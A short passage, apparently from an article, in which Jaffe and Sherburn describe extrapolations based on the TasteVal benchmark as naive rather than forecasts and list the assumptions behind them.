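Jaffe and Sherburn call these results naive extrapolations, not forecasts. The calculation assumes that the rate since December continues and that it applies equally to research on far larger computing clusters. It also assumes that skills TasteVal doesn't test, such as choosing which problems are worth solving, improve just as quickly.
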